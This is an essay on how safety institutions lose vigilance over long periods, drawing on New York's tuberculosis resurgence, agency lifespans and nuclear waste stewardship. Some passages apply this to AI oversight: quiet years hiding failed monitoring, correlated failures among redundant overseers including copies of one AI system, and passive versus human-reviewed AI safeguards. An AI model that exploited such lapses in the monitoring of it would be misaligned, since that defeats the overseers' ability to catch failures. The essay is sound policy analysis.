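# How to keep a safety institution vigilant for centuries

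## Why safety institutions lose vigilance when nothing goes wrong

A safety institution is a lasting body whose task is to prevent, detect or limit a severe harm. Examples include flood boards, epidemic services and nuclear inspectorates, and governments have recently begun to set up similar bodies for advanced AI. Such institutions often continue to exist after they have lost their vigilance. During long quiet periods, the money spent on them looks wasted, their rules look fussy, and the people who remember why the rules exist retire. The design problem is how to build an institution that still works after a century or more of these pressures.

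### Tuberculosis in New York

New York City's fight against tuberculosis (TB) shows the whole sequence. TB is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Drugs generally cure it if the patient keeps taking them for six months or more. The city arguably invented TB control. In 1893 Hermann Biggs, an inspector in the health department, reported that the disease was both communicable and preventable. His program of case reporting, laboratory tests and home visits became the model for the rest of the country, according to *TB Notes* (2000), a newsletter of the CDC, the federal public health agency. The city's cases fell from 32,065 in 1910 to 4,699 in 1960 and 2,590 in 1970, according to *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (Angulo, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

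New York's spending on TB then fell from $40 million a year between 1968 and 1973 to $23 to 25 million in 1978, according to the lung physician Lee Reichman in *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (1991). Adjusted for inflation, the cut was closer to 60 percent, because US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978. Several funders had withdrawn within a few years of each other. Between 1970 and 1972, the federal government phased out its dedicated TB grants in favor of block grants, which states could choose whether to spend on TB. The city's fiscal crisis followed. In 1979 New York State ended a contract that had paid for half the program, and direct federal support to the city fell from $1.4 million that year to $283,000 in 1980.

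Anyone watching the case counts would have seen no reason to object. New York City's 1978 tuberculosis rate, 17.2 cases per 100,000 people, was the lowest the city had ever recorded, and it stayed the lowest until 2000. By 1992 the rate had tripled to 52.0, or 3,811 cases.

The counts did not show what happened to patients after diagnosis. *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (Brudney and Dobkin, 1991) followed 224 consecutive TB patients admitted to a large public hospital in the first nine months of 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment and lost track of 89 percent of those before they finished it. Within a year, 48 were back with active disease. The hospital discharged 40 of these on treatment again and lost track of at least 35 a second time. Patients who stop treatment early can keep infecting others and can develop resistant bacteria. A citywide survey in 1991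 found that 19 percent of TB cultures were resistant to both of the main drugs, up from roughly 3 percent in a survey seven years earlier.

Experts had warned the city repeatedly. In *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London*, Hayward and Coker (2000) report that the need for action was recognized in 1987, but a clear plan did not begin until 1992. By 1995, they report, the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. Hospital stays alone cost $179 million in 1990, according to a study cited in *Tuberculosis* (1995), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Preventive treatment for an infected person who was not yet ill cost about $150.

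If the real gap between the 1973 and 1978 budgets persisted until 1991, the cuts saved the city and its funders roughly $1 billion in 1995 prices, which is comparable to the $1 billion cost. The stronger objection to the cuts is that TB deaths rose from 143 in 1980 to 256 in 1990, and that the city now had a form of the disease that could cost $100,000 to $200,000 per patient to treat.

Once recovery started, it was quick. The city's main tool was directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow the pills. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995) reports that enrollment rose from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300, and that cases fell 21 percent between 1992 and 1994. Cases resistant to both main drugs fell from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998. City Journal's *Asbestos and TB* puts the city's TB budget for 1993 at $40 million,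 the same nominal figure as in 1973, when it would have bought about three times as much. The two budgets may not cover the same things, but if they roughly do, money was only part of what the program had lost.

AIDS may explain part of the resurgence of TB. HIV infection makes latent TB far more likely to turn active, and half of Brudney and Dobkin's patients had HIV or AIDS. A federal advisory council, in *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* (2020), lists HIV, immigration and poor infection control in hospitals, shelters and jails alongside the funding cuts as causes of the national resurgence. The causes also overlap. Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis*, argue that the same budget decisions contributed to the city's TB, HIV and homicide epidemics.

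Two findings suggest that the institution's lapse was still partly responsible. In Brudney and Dobkin's sample, patients without AIDS were more likely to abandon treatment than those with it. And when the city restored supervision in the middle of the HIV epidemic, cases fell by more than 20 percent among people with HIV as well. HIV made the lapse much more damaging. Data from one city cannot support Reichman's stronger claim that disease rises in proportion to the money withdrawn.

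### Survival is not vigilance

The TB program always had clinics, staff and a budget line, and it reported its cases every year. But it had lost its vigilance, the ability to notice a threat and act on it in time. A lapse is a period in which an institution exists but would miss a real threat or fail to act on one. New York's lapse began sometime in the 1970s, while the numbers were still improving, and lasted until about 1992.

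Rising case counts can mislead too. The advocacy organization Treatment Action Group (2018) testified that city TB funding had fallen from $16.43 million in 2007, adjusted for inflation, to $8.59 million, and that several clinics had closed. Cases reached a low of 444 in 2020 and then climbed to 832 in 2024. Although the rise resembles that of the 1980s, 83 percent of the 2024 patients completed treatment, and only 14 had multidrug-resistant disease. In 1989, 40 percent of patients did not complete treatment by Hayward and Coker's figure, and more than half did not according to the program's later directors. Cases therefore rose between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious lapse in the program, whereas in 1978 they were at their lowest level up to then even as the city's defenses against TB were deteriorating. Judging such an institution requires checking whether it can still do its work, which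 in this case means whether patients finish their drugs.

Vigilance decays by three main routes, and New York took all of them.

The first is a shrinking budget. In Reichman's "U-shaped curve of concern", a program's indicators improve, the need for it stops feeling urgent, funders move the money elsewhere, and the disease returns. He presented the idea at a conference in 1972, before the worst of New York's cuts. Malaria has returned in many countries in the same way.

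Standards also loosen. Paula Fujiwara and Thomas Frieden, who both directed the city's program, recall in CDC's newsletter a long-time employee who had watched cases rise year after year. Asked how that felt, the employee said, "We thought that's just the way it was." Staff knew they should search for lost patients, but new infectious cases took up their time, and losing patients had become ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls a related process normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of a safety norm as normal because no disaster followed.

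Institutions also lose knowledge. Health department supervision of treatment was one of Biggs's policies in the 1890s, yet a century later the same newsletter called observed therapy "old, yet new." The city's other key practice, the director's personal review of every patient's treatment, began after a visit from Karel Styblo, a TB specialist who had worked in Nicaragua. New York, which had once taught the world TB control, now had to learn some of it from abroad. It had lost some of its institutional memory, meaning the records, skills and reasons that let current staff understand and repeat what earlier staff did. Towns on floodplains forget in much the same way once the people who saw the last flood have died.

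These causes reinforce one another. A smaller budget means fewer staff, overloaded staff cut corners, and new recruits learn those shortcuts as the normal way to do the job. Monitoring also declines. Hayward and Coker note that early in the epidemic, New York did not routinely collect data on drug resistance or treatment completion, which delayed recognition of the problem.

### Why success hides its own evidence

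All of this happens because people outside an institution can't tell a disaster it prevented from one that was never going to happen.

A legislator who has only a long record without disaster to go on cannot tell whether a safety institution is working well or is barely needed. Let *p* be the chance that a serious threat arises in a given year, and *v* the chance that the institution stops it. The chance of a year without disaster is then 1 − *p*(1 − *v*). If the danger is serious, with *p* at 5 percent, and the institution is excellent, with *v* at 98 percent, that chance is 99.9 percent. It is also 99.9 percent if the danger is trivial, with *p* at 0.1 percent, and there is no institution at all. In both cases, the chance of fifty years in a row without disaster is about 95 percent.

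Decay is nearly as hard to see. If the danger remains but *v* falls from 98 percent to 50, the next ten years still have a 78 percent chance of passing without incident. Abolishing the institution lowers that chance only to 60 percent, so a finance minister who closes it will probably seem to have made the right decision for a decade.

It is easier to stay vigilant against TB than against a threat that strikes once a century. Even in 1978, the year with the fewest cases before the epidemic, New York had more than a thousand, and each was a chance to check whether the system worked. The city still took over a decade to respond. An institution guarding against the rarer threat gets no such regular evidence unless it creates its own.

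### Constancy, and the limits of trial and error

New York eventually learned by trial and error, making cuts, seeing the damage, and then rebuilding. This was slow and people died, but the error was visible within about fifteen years and the city could largely reverse it.

For long-lived dangers such as nuclear waste, a public agency makes promises that people not yet born will have to keep. In *Assuring institutional constancy*, La Porte and Keller (1996) wrote that such an agency needs "institutional constancy", meaning that it keeps to a commitment and achieves its results over many generations of staff.

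Constancy is easy to confuse with inertia. A constant organization keeps its purpose and its results, and may have to change nearly everything else to do so, including the offices, forms and routines that an inert one preserves. The United States had more than 700 TB sanatoriums in 1938 and only a handful by 1970. An inert program would have kept them open, but closing them was reasonable because drugs had made long confinement unnecessary for most patients. New York closed its beds but did not then make sure that the patients, now at home and unwatched, still got cured, as a constant program would have.

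The argument for constancy is that some institutions can't rely on trial and error. Trial and error works only if results arrive soon enough to correct the people making the decisions, and if the errors are small enough to survive. If a waste store leaks two centuries after it was sealed, its designers learn nothing, and their successors may already have repeated the mistake at every other site. If a single error could destroy the institution or those it protects, there may be no chance to try again. In both situations, the institution has to perform well before it can learn how from experience, and keep performing well without results to encourage it.

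I think that is the right conclusion about *outcomes*, though it

 leaves room for learning from other evidence. New York could have tracked treatment completion in 1978 and seen trouble years before the case counts turned. Near misses and deliberate tests can play the same part for rarer harms. The argument rules out waiting for the disaster to supply the lesson, and an institution that accepts it has to find its lessons elsewhere.

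A convenient unit for measuring how long a commitment must hold is the work generation, the time it takes for most of an institution's staff to turn over, which is about 20 years. Seven work generations, or about 140 years, is a reasonable yardstick for a commitment that has to outlast everyone who made it. Counted from Biggs's 1893 report, New York's tuberculosis program will reach that age in 2033, but it has already lapsed at least once for more than ten years. La Porte and Keller also propose a basis for analyzing and improving institutional constancy, which matters most to whoever drafts a founding charter.

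AI oversight raises the same question. The term covers the evaluation, monitoring, inspection and regulation of AI systems and their developers by people or bodies able to intervene. If oversight is meant to prevent rare and severe failures, a run of quiet years will be as ambiguous as in the calculation above: the overseers may be good at their work, the systems may never have been dangerous, or the failure may not have happened yet. Trial and error is weakest where a failure would leave little chance to try again, as some of the feared AI failures would. The bodies doing this work are also still in their first work generation, so they have no record of constancy. Apart from drug resistance, the TB bacterium of 1990 was much the same as the one Biggs knew, whereas AI systems change substantially within a year. An overseer could therefore keep its full budget, rules and staff and still lapse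 because its methods had stayed the same.

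## Setting the time horizon and the tolerable rate of lapses

Anyone designing a safety institution has to decide early how many years the protection must hold and what share of those years the institution may acceptably spend off guard. The first number depends on how long the danger lasts, regardless of how long the agencies in charge survive. A river will flood for as long as it runs, and spent nuclear fuel stays hazardous for many thousands of years. Designers can use the record of past organizations to estimate what the institution will have to survive. Over 200 years, or ten work generations, that probably includes the end of its own legal form.

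### How long organizations last

Listed companies disappear quickly. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed 26,561 firms on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a firm as born when it first reported sales as a listed company and as dead in the year its reports stopped. Half of the firms were gone after about ten years, and the yearly risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age. Many of these firms had not failed, since mergers and acquisitions made up 45 percent of the deaths and bankruptcy and liquidation only 8 percent.

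US federal agencies last longer, but how much longer depends on which ones the researcher counts. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) checked which agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 15 percent had disappeared, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) covered agencies created between 1946 and 1997 that appeared in the government's official manual, excluding advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of these 426 agencies had gone, or 59 percent (Lewis prints 62). That is about 3.8 percent a year over the 6,550 agency-years in his data, compared with roughly 0.3 percent a year in Kaufman's sample.

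Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. A safety institution could be terminated like this without anyone losing protection, if its successor takes on its skills as well as its duties.

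The constitution above an agency may not last much longer than the agency itself. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. They treated a system as ended when a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. Their survival model included the 192 systems still in force by treating each as having lasted at least its present age. They estimated that more than half of constitutions will last less than twenty years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years.

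Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied the same kind of analysis to 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. A human's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). But the dates for states reflect rough agreement among experts, and the "end" of a state can mean anything from full collapse to a change of dynasty, as Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. Scheffer's team also left out states from after 1800, and he told Resource, in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for present ones.

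These studies differ on how an organization's age affects its risk. For firms the risk is flat, and for premodern states it climbs for two centuries. It peaks about five years after founding for US agencies (Carpenter and Lewis, *Political Learning from Rare Events*, 2004) and at about age fifteen for constitutions (Elkins, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, I-CONnect, 2009). A founder therefore can't assume that an institution will be safe once it is old. Assuming a constant yearly risk is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and none of this evidence supports a better assumption for safety institutions in general.

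These researchers all measured survival, so their figures give only an upper limit on vigilance. New York's tuberculosis program, for example, would count as surviving in every year of its lapse.

### Survivorship bias

Kaufman's and Lewis's results differ by a factor of about twelve, and much of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman drew his sample. It omitted every agency that had failed by 1923 and any founded after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Kaufman admitted that his selection heavily favored continuity. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed some filter.

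The same bias affects most writing about very old organizations, including the often-repeated figures on old companies. *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, by Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, cites a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old, 3,100 of them in Japan. Rose names no source, but the numbers match a 2008 Bank of Korea study that found 5,586 such companies, with 3,146 in Japan and 837 in Germany (Taipei Times, 2015). The journalist Nomura (2012) credits nearly the same country figures to a Japanese management society, so the bank and the society may have used the same list.

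Other counts are very different. Shinkin Central Bank (2018) reports that Toshio Goto, a specialist in family firms, found 3,937 in Japan and 1,850 in Germany in 2011. The research firm Teikoku Databank counts only 1,813 in Japan, according to Asia Business Daily, and Funabashi's *Businesses Made in Nippon* gives about 1,200 out of 1.24 million businesses.

To estimate a company's odds of reaching 200 years from even the highest of these counts, one needs to know how many companies people had founded by the early nineteenth century, including those that failed. Daepp and colleagues think such records are almost certainly unavailable, so they extrapolated from their own data instead. With a constant risk of about 10 percent a year, not one company in 100 million should last 200 years. The result is sensitive to the rate. A half-life of exactly ten years implies a risk nearer 7 percent, and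 about 100 of the 100 million should last that long. Both figures are far below the thousands that exist. One likely reason is that the old firms are a different kind of business. Rose notes that 90 percent of them have 300 employees or fewer, and few of those would ever have appeared in a database of listed companies.

Luck alone can produce long-lived institutions. Suppose 10,000 identical institutions each have a 2 percent chance of failing every year. After 200 years, about 176 will remain. A researcher who interviews them will hear about their prudence and strong culture, and will find traits that many of them share, even though they were no different from the 9,824 that failed. Rose reports that 23 percent of companies over 300 years old are in the alcohol business. That might mean brewing is unusually durable, or just that a great many firms in 1700 were breweries. Rose acknowledges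 this problem in an account of a workshop at the Long Now Foundation, writing that the lessons of some of the longest-lived organizations are the hardest to apply elsewhere, because their success depended on circumstances that will not recur.

The remedy is to track every body founded in the same period, whether or not it survived. Boin and colleagues did this for the 63 federal bodies set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, and 16 still existed in 2007. Researchers can then look for what the 16 had that the other 47 lacked. Lessons drawn only from surviving bodies, including those in histories of old inspectorates and water boards, deserve much less weight.

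### The price of an unbroken record

The most natural target for a safety institution is never to lapse. If it has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a lapse in any given year, its chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. Over two centuries the chance is 13 percent.

To have a 90 percent chance of 200 unbroken years, the institution needs a yearly chance of failure, *q*, such that (1 − *q*)^200 = 0.9. That makes *q* about 0.05 percent, or one lapse in 1,900 years. Nobody could check such a claim about a real institution, since even a hundred years without a lapse would be weak evidence for it. The organizational data also suggest higher failure rates. At the loss rate in Kaufman's favorable sample, an agency has about an even chance of surviving 200 years, with or without lapses, and at the rate in Lewis's, the chance is below one in 2,000.

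An institution that depends on never lapsing will probably fail. If its founders assume it will never lapse, their charter won't give anyone the job of noticing when it does.

### Allowing for repair

New York's program lapsed and recovered. In a better model, an institution does this many times, staying alert for *A* years on average and then lapsing for an average of *L* years. Over the long run, it is off guard *L* / (*A* + *L*) of the time. With alert periods of 30 years and lapses of five, that is 5/35, or 14 percent. Shortening the lapses to one year reduces it to 1/31, or 3 percent.

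What matters is whether a threat arrives during a lapse. Suppose threats come at random, once a century on average, and that an alert institution always stops them. In 200 years one expects two threats. At 14 percent off guard, the expected number that find the institution unready is 2 × 0.14, or about 0.29. When *x* random events are expected, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*x*), which here comes to 25 percent. With one-year lapses it comes to 6 percent. (The formula slightly overstates the risk, because two threats may fall within the same lapse. The exact answer for five-year lapses is nearer 24 percent.)

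Both versions of the institution will almost certainly lapse and so fail a standard that allows no lapses, even though one exposes the public to four times the risk of the other.

Only the ratio of *L* to *A* matters in this model, so cutting the average lapse from five years to one does as much good as lengthening the average alert spell from 30 years to 150. Shortening lapses that much is hard but imaginable, while lengthening alert spells that much would require more than seven work generations in a row to stay alert through long periods in which little happens. This is the main reason to spend money on finding lapses, for instance by testing staff with fake threats, as well as on preventing them. Finding a lapse isn't enough, though, as New York showed when it took five years to act on its warnings.

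The same formula turns a tolerable risk into a tolerable rate of lapses. Say the founders will accept a 10 percent chance of being off guard when a threat arrives in the next 200 years. Then *x* can be at most 0.105, and since they expect two threats in that time, the institution can be off guard at most 5.3 percent of the time. If lapses last five years, alert spells must average about 90 years. If lapses last one year, alert spells need to average only 18 years, slightly less than one work generation.

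The threat rate is the least certain input, because nobody can know it well for something that happens once a century. If the true rate is once in 50 years, the tolerable share falls by half, to 2.6 percent. Founders who are unsure should probably plan for the higher rate, because overestimating the threat only costs money.

### Adding a second overseer

Redundancy looks like an easy way to reach such figures. A second institution could watch for the same threat, with either one able to stop it alone. If each is off guard 14 percent of the time and their lapses are independent, both are off guard at once only 2 percent of the time (0.14 × 0.14). The chance of an unguarded threat in 200 years then falls from 25 percent to 4 percent.

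This depends on who has the power to act. If the law requires both bodies to agree before anyone intervenes, a lapse in either one lets the threat through. The pair is then off guard 27 percent of the time, and the risk rises to 41 percent.

Independence is the harder condition. Two overseers may draw on the same budget, recruit from the same profession, rely on the same data or answer to the same minister, and then one cause can disable both. Suppose that half of each overseer's time off guard comes from causes that strike both at once. With alert spells of 30 years and a threat once a century, the chance of meeting a threat off guard within 200 years is as follows:

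| Average lapse | Share of time each is off guard | One overseer | Two, independent | Two, half of time off guard shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 33% | 49% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 years | 14% | 25% | 4% | 14% |
| 1 year | 3% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |

With five-year lapses, the shared causes cancel about half the benefit of adding a second overseer. A third lowers the risk only from 14 percent to 13, and adding more can't bring it much lower. Beyond that point, the only useful step is to reduce what the overseers have in common. Copies of one AI system voting on the same question are an extreme case, because they share nearly everything.

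It is hard to say how large the shared portion is in practice. Lewis's data offer a hint, although they cover the abolition of agencies, not their lapses. Wartime made termination roughly two and a half times as likely across all kinds of agency. For an agency created while one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, a complete switch to the other party raised the risk of termination by 236 percent. Two bodies set up by the same coalition would face that increase at the same time. Having several funders did not protect New York's program, because they cut back at nearly the same time.

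The table also leaves out the possibility that staff at each body may relax because they count on the other one. If that raised each overseer's share of time off guard from 14 percent to 25 percent, the risk with two otherwise independent overseers would be 12 percent instead of 4 percent.

### Where the model breaks

The calculation assumes that threats arrive independently of the institution's state, but lapses often make them more likely. New York's lapse helped to create the drug-resistant tuberculosis it then had to fight. Lax inspection can likewise encourage the practices that inspectors exist to prevent, and an attacker who notices that the guards are asleep will strike then. If threats are five times as frequent during a lapse, the 200-year risk for a single overseer with five-year lapses rises from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. With one-year lapses, it rises from 6 percent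 to about 26 percent. Keeping lapses short still greatly reduces the risk, but it is no longer enough to make the institution safe.

Repair may also fail, though the model assumes that every lapse ends and that staff in the hundredth year can restore vigilance as readily as staff in the tenth. Lost knowledge slows recovery, and a legislature may abolish the institution before anyone notices that it has stopped working. The average can mislead, because one 60-year lapse adds as much time off guard as sixty one-year lapses. So a designer needs to limit the longest lapse as well as the typical one, and to give an outside body some way to rebuild the institution if it can't rebuild itself.

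Most importantly, the tolerable rate of lapses depends on whether society can recover after a threat gets through. A city can recover from an epidemic, as New York did, so a 25 percent chance of one such failure in two centuries, though bad, might be bearable. If the harm is irreversible, a society might insist on a chance of something like one in 1,000 over 200 years. With a threat once a century, the institution could then be off guard only 0.05 percent of the time, and if its alert spells last 30 years, its lapses would have to average less than six days. None of the agencies that Lewis or Boin and colleagues followed offers any reason to think a human organization can do that. Most of the protection against such a harm therefore has to come from making the threat rarer, or from safeguards that keep working while the staff are off guard.

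## Deciding what should depend on permanent human oversight

If a lapse of a few days could be fatal, the protection has to work when nobody is alert. Designers therefore need to distinguish active control from passive safety. Active control, such as a guard at a fence, works only while people keep monitoring, maintaining or guarding. Passive safety, such as half a kilometer of rock over the hazard, keeps working after people stop attending to it. Most safeguards mix the two, so designers have to decide how much of the protection should depend on future generations of staff.

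Engineers and regulators have argued about this longest over radioactive waste, which becomes less dangerous at a known rate. *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes?*, by the law professors Applegate and Dycus (1998), applies a rule of thumb to the contaminated sites of the US nuclear weapons program. The rule is that a radioactive material stays hazardous for about ten half-lives, by which time about a thousandth of it is left. Strontium-90, with a half-life of 29 years, needs isolating for nearly three centuries, or 15 work generations. Plutonium-239, with a half-life of 24,000 years, needs about 12,000 work generations. During a century of perfect guarding, 91 percent of the strontium would decay, but only 0.3 percent of the plutonium. The weapons sites also hold mercury and asbestos, which never decay.

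### A hundred years of credit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets standards for the disposal of spent fuel and other long-lived waste, limits how long planners may rely on people to look after a disposal site. Under EPA's *Assurance requirements* (2006), operators should maintain active controls for as long as practicable. But when they calculate how well the site will isolate the waste over 10,000 years, as they must, they may count active controls only for the first 100 years after disposal.

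The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a similar limit for low-level waste, most of which operators bury near the surface. Under the NRC's *Institutional requirements*, a federal or state government must own the land, control access and monitor the site. The site's safety may not depend on those controls for more than 100 years after the government takes over the site.

The 100-year limit applies to what planners may assume, and neither agency wants the guards to leave when it ends. NRC can order a longer program, but the operator still gets credit for only 100 years of it. Without the limit, planners could lower a site's calculated risk by promising to keep people away. Applegate and Dycus explain that US cleanup law measures risk partly by exposure, so a contaminated site that nobody visits counts as low-risk even though the contamination is still there. On paper, a fence can therefore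 substitute for removing the contamination, usually for much less money, but later generations have to maintain the fence. The limit prevents planners from relying on that substitute after year 100.

A hundred years is a generous lifespan to assume for a custodian, judging by actual agencies. A custodian would have a 74 percent chance of lasting a century at the loss rate in Kaufman's favorable sample of federal agencies, but only a 2 percent chance at the rate in Lewis's data. These figures don't account for successor agencies, and they measure survival rather than vigilance.

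EPA also requires the most permanent markers and records practicable, and it limits the credit it gives for those too. The main test has been the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a New Mexico salt bed for military waste contaminated with plutonium. EPA may assume that WIPP's markers and records reduce the chance of someone digging into the waste, but for several hundred years at most, and it may never assume that they eliminate that chance. The Department of Energy, which runs WIPP, asked for this credit in the 1990s, and EPA refused the request.

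Both 100-year limits appear to remain in force as of December 2026. EPA does not appear to have amended its rule in 2025 or 2026, and the American Nuclear Society (2026), a professional body, treated EPA's standards as current in August. NRC is rewriting its low-level waste rules under a 2025 presidential order to reform the agency. The changes listed in Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026) open new disposal routes for more hazardous waste but do not change the limit. An earlier draft, NRC's *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, kept the limit and only clarified that it applies to technical analyses. Final rules were due around November 2026, according to NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Public Meeting* (2026), but none seems to have appeared by early December.

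The proposed rules would make the gap between how long a site is guarded and how long it stays hazardous more explicit. *Guidance for Conducting Technical Analyses for 10 CFR Part 61* (Esh, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes analyses that cover 1,000 years after a site closes, or 10,000 years if it holds large amounts of long-lived material. The guarding credited in these analyses would cover 10 percent of the shorter period and 1 percent of the longer one.

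Physical barriers have to protect people for the rest of the time, and the NRC's requirements for them depend on the class of waste. Class B waste, which takes roughly 300 years to decay to acceptable levels, should come in a form that holds together for 300 years. The more hazardous Class C waste needs deeper burial, for example under five meters of cover, or a barrier that will deter intruders for 500 years. The draft also limits the dose to someone who accidentally enters the site after the guards have gone to 5 millisieverts a year, compared with the 3 or so that Americans receive from natural sources.

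### How a deep repository works unattended

Groundwater is the main natural way buried waste could return to the surface. It would have to reach the waste, dissolve some of it and carry it upward. EPA therefore requires both engineered and natural barriers, so that some would still work if one assumption proved wrong.

The barriers in the Finnish and Swedish design and at WIPP need no staff, power or budget. In the first, the spent fuel is a ceramic that dissolves very slowly. Workers seal it in copper canisters, pack the canisters in clay that swells when wet, and place them in granite more than 400 meters down. To carry radioactive material out, water would have to seep through the clay, corrode the copper, dissolve the fuel, and then travel back through rock that traps many radioactive elements. WIPP relies more on its geology. Salt flows slowly under the weight of the rock above, so the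 rooms gradually close around the waste. The salt bed is about 250 million years old, and it would have dissolved long ago if groundwater flowed through it.

In 1984, a task force set up by the Department of Energy concluded that human interference would be the largest source of risk after a nuclear waste repository closed (Mraz 2018, *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories*). Past drilling around the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant implies 67 boreholes per square kilometer over 10,000 years, or about one every 150 years. More recent drilling implies 148, or about one every 68 years. Nobody knows whether people will still be drilling for oil and gas in the year 5000, but if they are, a few generations that forgot about the repository would be enough for someone to drill into it. The EPA tells planners to avoid places with valuable resources unless the site has advantages that make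 up for the risk.

Passive safety also begins only when the repository closes, and until then the site needs decades of competent active control. In 2014 a drum at WIPP burst and released radiation because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter as an absorbent. The plant opened in 1999, and Mraz reports that its planned closure has slipped from the early 2030s to 2050. By then it will have run for about two and a half work generations, and the plan is to keep fences, gates and armed guards there for 100 years after that.

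A planned repository may never open. NRC staff confirmed in NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (2026) that high-level waste must still go to a geologic repository, but the United States has none for its commercial spent fuel. The deep repository that the rules assign to some of the more hazardous low-level waste does not exist either, NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in June, according to Power Magazine. In the meantime, people have to look after the waste in storage. A plan to rely on passive safety later therefore still requires active control now, and the interim arrangements may not have been designed to last.

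### The case for lasting institutions, and for planning on their failure

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain, though one he thought worth making. In exchange for a nearly inexhaustible source of energy, society would have to supply "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it was not used to.

The argument is hard to rebut for the parts of the nuclear industry that can't be buried. Oak Ridge had itself tested waste disposal in a Kansas salt mine in the 1960s, and a good repository might spare later generations most of the work of guarding waste. But reactors, fuel plants and plutonium shipments need skilled people for as long as society uses nuclear power. A society that depends on that power can't easily give it up when its institutions weaken, even though that is when it would be most prudent to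 do so.

In 2000 a committee of the US National Academies advised the Department of Energy to assume that the barriers and land-use controls at the old weapons sites would eventually fail. The committee said planners should, where practical, reduce the contamination instead of isolating it and relying on stewardship. Applegate and Dycus had already counted as many as 81 sites that would need long-term surveillance and had concluded that the existing legal controls were unlikely to last.

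The case for the committee's advice is that the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. A department that plans for failure and turns out to be wrong has spent too much on digging and thicker covers. If it plans for success and is wrong, a developer may build houses on a site whose records have gone missing. But the expense is a valid objection. Estimates made in the 1990s for cleaning up the whole weapons complex ranged from $147 billion to $350 billion, and for some materials, removal only moves the hazard to another site.

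The committee was pessimistic about physical barriers as well as people. Passive safety relies on forecasts over thousands of years, which can be wrong. The American Nuclear Society raises this objection to the NRC's 2026 proposal, which would require an applicant to demonstrate that an intruder "will not" receive more than the permitted dose. The society wants the wording to reflect how much such an analysis depends on assumptions about future behavior.

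Weinberg and the committee can both be right. Weinberg described what institutions must do while a technology is in use, and the committee warned planners not to stake people's lives on institutions doing it. The two positions conflict where no passive option exists, because safety then depends on the institutions.

### Rolling stewardship

Some critics of burying nuclear waste prefer rolling stewardship, in which each generation keeps the waste where it can inspect and retrieve it, then passes the duty, records and skills to the next. Mraz dates the proposal to 1999. Gordon Edwards, a Canadian campaigner against nuclear power, is a prominent advocate.

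A sealed repository is difficult to inspect and harder to repair. If its engineers misjudged the rock, the first sign may be contamination in a well, centuries after anyone knew what lay below. Staff at a retrievable store can find a leak early and repackage the waste, and later generations can use methods that don't exist yet. People also have less reason to remember waste once it is buried. In 2017, the European Commission reviewed national waste programs and found that only a few countries with nuclear power had detailed plans for the time after closure, mainly for shallow sites.

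Rolling stewardship is unreliable as a permanent arrangement because the chance that every handover succeeds falls as the number of handovers grows. If each handover between work generations has a 99 percent chance of success, there is an 86 percent chance that all 15 handovers needed for strontium-90 would succeed. There is essentially no chance that all 12,000 needed for plutonium would.

Advocates of stewardship reasonably answer that it has to last only until someone finds a better solution, and that a missed handover need not be a disaster, because a later generation can rediscover the store and repair it. The second answer works only if the containers hold in the meantime. Stewardship is therefore much safer for waste in dry casks than for recently discharged fuel in a pool. Air cools the casks without pumps, and they should last for decades, whereas the water in a pool can boil away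 within days or weeks if the cooling stops.

EPA's rules already reflect part of this view. Operators must monitor a closed repository by methods that don't endanger its isolation, and must choose a design that leaves most of the waste removable for a reasonable period. Later generations can then correct a mistake, and are still protected if they don't. For waste that a repository can hold, this seems better than either sealing it beyond reach or relying on people to look after it forever.

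### What passive safety would mean for AI

An AI safeguard is passive if it still works when nobody is reading the alerts or updating the tests. Withholding a dangerous capability from a model is passive, because nobody then has to stop the model from using it. A model that reliably avoided harm without supervision would also qualify, and much technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on their operators' goals and intentions, could help produce one. A filter that sends suspicious requests to a human reviewer is active, because it works only while someone reviews them.

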